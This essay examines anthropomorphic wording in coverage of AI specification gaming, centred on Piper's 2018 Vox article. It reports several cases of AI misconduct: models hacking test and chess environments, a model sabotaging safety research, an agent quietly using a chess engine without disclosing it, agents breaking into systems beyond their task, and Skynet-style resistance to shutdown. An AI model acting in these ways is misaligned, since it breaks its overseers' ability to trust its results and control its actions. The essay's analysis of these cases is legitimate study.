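Piper's 2018 article is easy to follow partly because it describes computers as if they were people. Piper writes that one program "realized" it could get more points, and that the Q\*bert researchers didn't know how theirs had "cheated". By 2026 journalists, linguists and AI researchers were arguing about such verbs. Most were thinking of other people's articles, but the objections apply to her wording too.

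### How Piper explains the problem

Early in the article, before the cases from Krakovna's list, Piper gives an example of specification gaming that readers can follow without technical knowledge. In it, people tell a system to get a high score in a video game. They want it to play fairly and improve, but if it can hack the scoring system, it will do that. "It's doing great by the metric we gave it," she writes. Most readers know what a high score is and that there are unfair ways to get one, so she can explain the idea of a proxy without using the word "proxy".

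She connects this to harms her readers may already have heard about. A system that predicts which offenders will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions will probably be biased too. The comparison is loose, because a biased predictor copies faults in its data rather than exploiting anything, and Krakovna probably wouldn't have put it on the list. But it makes the risk seem less confined to the future.

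Piper also says that the trouble with today's systems doesn't come from malice or a wish for revenge, and she borrows Hawking's image of someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric project without hating ants. This is the best argument for her style. Many readers come to the subject picturing a hateful robot from a film, and she gives them a badly specified task instead, a problem familiar to anyone who has worked to a poorly chosen sales target. That is much closer to what went wrong in Krcah's simulator.

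### The objection to human verbs

Readers who learn that a program cheated will tend to assume that it knew the rules and chose to break them, which none of Piper's four programs did. In the New York Times opinion piece *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They’re Human*, Weatherby (2026) objects specifically to the terms "cheating" and "reward hacking". Weatherby accepts saying that a dog loves its owner or calling a chatbot "you", but argues that the harmful kind of anthropomorphism starts in AI research and spreads to headlines and policy, where it adds to panic.

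Weatherby's example is the Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sabotaged safety research. The researchers compared the model to Edmund in "King Lear", who hears himself called base and decides to live up to it. They also found that if they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it went on exploiting them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The example is awkward for Weatherby because whether the exploit counted as cheating affected what the model did next, so a writer who avoided the word would have missed part of the explanation.

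In September 2026 the Associated Press, whose style rules many newsrooms follow, warned journalists that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) describes an angry reaction from AI enthusiasts. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can’t really “go rogue”*, the agency wants journalists to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. Piper explains clearly what her four systems did, but she names only Krakovna and none of the people who built the systems. She writes that "we" set the task and "we" measured the wrong thing, without using "we" to mean anyone in particular.

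Many of the critics object most to how such words leave out the companies that build AI agents. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" shifts blame away from companies such as OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) takes the recent incidents seriously but calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, describes a decision that a headline about rogue agents leaves out. OpenAI removed many of its usual guardrails for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, though it found that its ordinary ChatGPT software and instructions made agents over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task.

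Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend describing what people build and use a system to do, and attributing agency to those people. They admit that the results can be longer and a little clunky, but in Piper's case they needn't be. Instead of writing that an AI "realized" something about a game, she could have written that a rule in Lenat's program added its own name to discoveries, and Lenat's rating system credited the rule for them. This version is hardly longer, mentions Lenat, and leaves out the game, which never existed.

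### What “want” can mean

Verbs normally used for people can also describe AI accurately. In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung points out that English speakers say a motor wants a tune-up or a cat wants in, without any theory of what the cat feels. Cheung uses the mathematician Timothy Gowers's definition of an AI system's wants as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". On this definition, "the AI wants the reward" is a checkable claim about behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness.

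Cheung distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human terms to predict what a system will do, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. The weak kind draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether describing something as having beliefs and desires helps to predict its behavior. The strong kind can make people too relaxed as well as too frightened. For example, someone might assume that an AI agent won't go to such lengths over a pointless test because no human would.

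Krishnan used to dislike anthropomorphic language but now finds it a succinct way to say what agents can and can't do. Krishnan also shows how easily a story can fit the known facts, since the Hugging Face agents could be described as an ant colony, students in an exam or prisoners planning a breakout. Dennett's test is stricter because a description must also let us predict what happens next.

Piper's verbs do badly on that test. If the Q\*bert program had cheated in the ordinary sense, we would expect it to use the million-point bug whenever it could, yet it scored low in most of its games. "A series of movements sometimes triggered a bug" is a better guide to its behavior. "They wanted a passing score" is quite a good guide to the behavior of the Hugging Face agents. It explains why they kept working after they had found the right flags, which they thought a scorer would reject. The intentional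 verbs therefore suit the systems of 2026 better than they suit the ones Piper was describing.

"Rogue" is less useful even for the newer systems, because it suggests an agent that has abandoned its assignment. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) argues nearly the opposite, that language models extend a plot somebody has already set in motion and can't step back to consider whether it has become absurd. "Can't" is probably too strong, because a few of the agents declined to take part. But the attack looks more like a task carried much too far than one abandoned.

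### The chess experiments

Whether "hack" is a fair word also depends on what people told the system to do. In "Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models" (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to beat Stockfish, a much stronger chess engine. The models were supposed to submit moves through a small program. Some instead edited the file that stored the board to give themselves a winning position.

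*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) gives the results from the study's third version, which replaced the figures in early press reports. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won a normal game. OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview tried to hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not tamper with the board until the researchers used a prompt that emphasized the opponent's strength. The judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them.

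Critics replied that the instructions did not forbid any of this. Palisade had invited the models to look around, had left the files unprotected, and had not described the game as part of a tournament or a test of chess skill. A programmer who wants to check that Stockfish resigns properly might edit the same file, and nobody would call that cheating. On this view, Palisade read bad behaviour into an ambiguous prompt, and the word "hack" predictably led to headlines about AI that cheats when it is losing.

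Defenders of the study answered that the rules of chess are well known, including to the models, and that several models given the same instructions did not tamper with anything. Ward weakens the second point by noting that o1 and o3-mini, which attempted no hacks, also had an unusual number of technical failures, so they may not have got far enough to try. Stronger evidence for the defenders is that o3 still tampered when Palisade removed the invitation to look around.

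Neither side could easily show how the models had understood the prompt. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tried different wording with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The chess test was also different, and was designed by Dean Valentine. The prompt said that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine in its final answer.

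Hoang thought that "your ability" might reasonably include tools, since OpenAI trains Astra to use them. Hoang linked the phrase to a short definition saying that the judgments must come from the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid engines. In all five games, Astra read the definition at the start, never used the engine, and lost. Hoang then tried 41 versions of the prompt three times each and ran the five most promising another ten times.

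| Wording | Games | Games with engine use |
|---|---|---|
| "Your ability" (original) | 20 | 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition in a linked file | 5 | 0 |
| "Your own reasoning", no file | 10 | 1 |
| Linked file: "Own reasoning." | 10 | 0 |
| Linked file: "Your own reasoning." | 10 | 0 |
| Linked file: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 10 | 0 |
| Linked file: "Your own knowledge." | 10 | 3 |

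Luck is a very poor explanation for the change. If the wording made no difference, the five games without an engine would all fall under the full definition about once in 53,130 tries, because there are 53,130 ways to pick five games out of 25. Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of a model knowingly breaking a rule, and that testers should distinguish knowingly breaking a rule from failing to infer an unstated one.

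Five games are too few to show that the problem is gone, though. If Astra still used the engine with probability r in each game, the chance of five games without it would be (1 − r)⁵, which stays above 5 percent until r reaches about 45 percent. Even with ten games, r could be as high as about 26 percent by the same measure. Hoang also tested only one model on one task.

The results also don't show why the definition worked. It may have cleared up a real misunderstanding, or it may have signalled that the testers cared about something Astra had already guessed. Astra didn't mention the engine, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but the prompt didn't ask how it had played.

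In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that a system that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try dozens of phrasings and see which worked, but someone using AI for a practical purpose has to know beforehand which will work. Long is describing Piper's badly set task, and the danger remains even if "cheated" is the wrong word for what Astra did.

Clear instructions may not be enough either. A caption in Olson's *AI's original sin is written into its training* (2026) says that simply telling a model not to cheat "doesn’t seem to help much". That is too sweeping given Hoang's games, but it fits the Hugging Face attack. Higgins, who blames OpenAI's poor restrictions, rejects the word "cheating" for that attack too. But the lack of a barrier didn't give these agents permission, and they had explicit instructions, so "cheating" is a fair word for what they did,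 though it is doubtful for Astra's first 20 games.

### The Terminator dispute

Piper has also faced the opposite complaint, that her way of explaining AI risk is too reassuring. In March 2021, Matt Yglesias played her a clip from *Terminator 2* on the Vox podcast The Weeds and asked whether that was for real. "I don't think AI risk looks much like Terminator," she answered. She said stories about robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject by making it sound ridiculous.

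The pseudonymous forum author skluug used this exchange as an example, while insisting that the point was not to pick on Piper. Skluug would have told Yglesias yes. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. According to skluug, this makes the films' plot plausible and the real risk worth worrying about.

A character in the first Terminator film explains that Skynet, a military computer system, saw all people as a threat. Skynet doesn't hate anyone, and in the clip that Yglesias had just played, it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. This is very close to Omohundro's argument, and Piper's chess program has the same reason to resist being shut down.

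skluug is right about Terminator, and Piper was wrong to use it as an example of hatred. skluug suspects that people reject the comparison mainly because they don't want to sound crazy, and calls this reasoning dishonest and short-sighted. People who hear "it's not like Terminator" and then hear an account of machines killing everyone may wonder what they have misunderstood. Piper's 2018 disaster scenario could easily have that effect.

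Others who worry about AI risk accept the comparison to the Terminator films, with exceptions. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* likens the threat to the films "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". skluug makes similar exceptions, and adds that if the films leave out superintelligence, the real risk is worse than the one they show.

Piper's Vox colleague Dylan Matthews had gone further in an article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Matthews described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and took this to mean persuasion. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of what he meant, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator". Someone who was evidently Matthews responded to skluug's post and admitted not having seen the film in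 a while.

Piper could have kept her accurate denial of malice and dropped her denial of any resemblance. Embracing the comparison is less certain to help. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who connected political support for asteroid defence with the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. But those films came out after a real comet's collision with Jupiter had been in the news, and Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.
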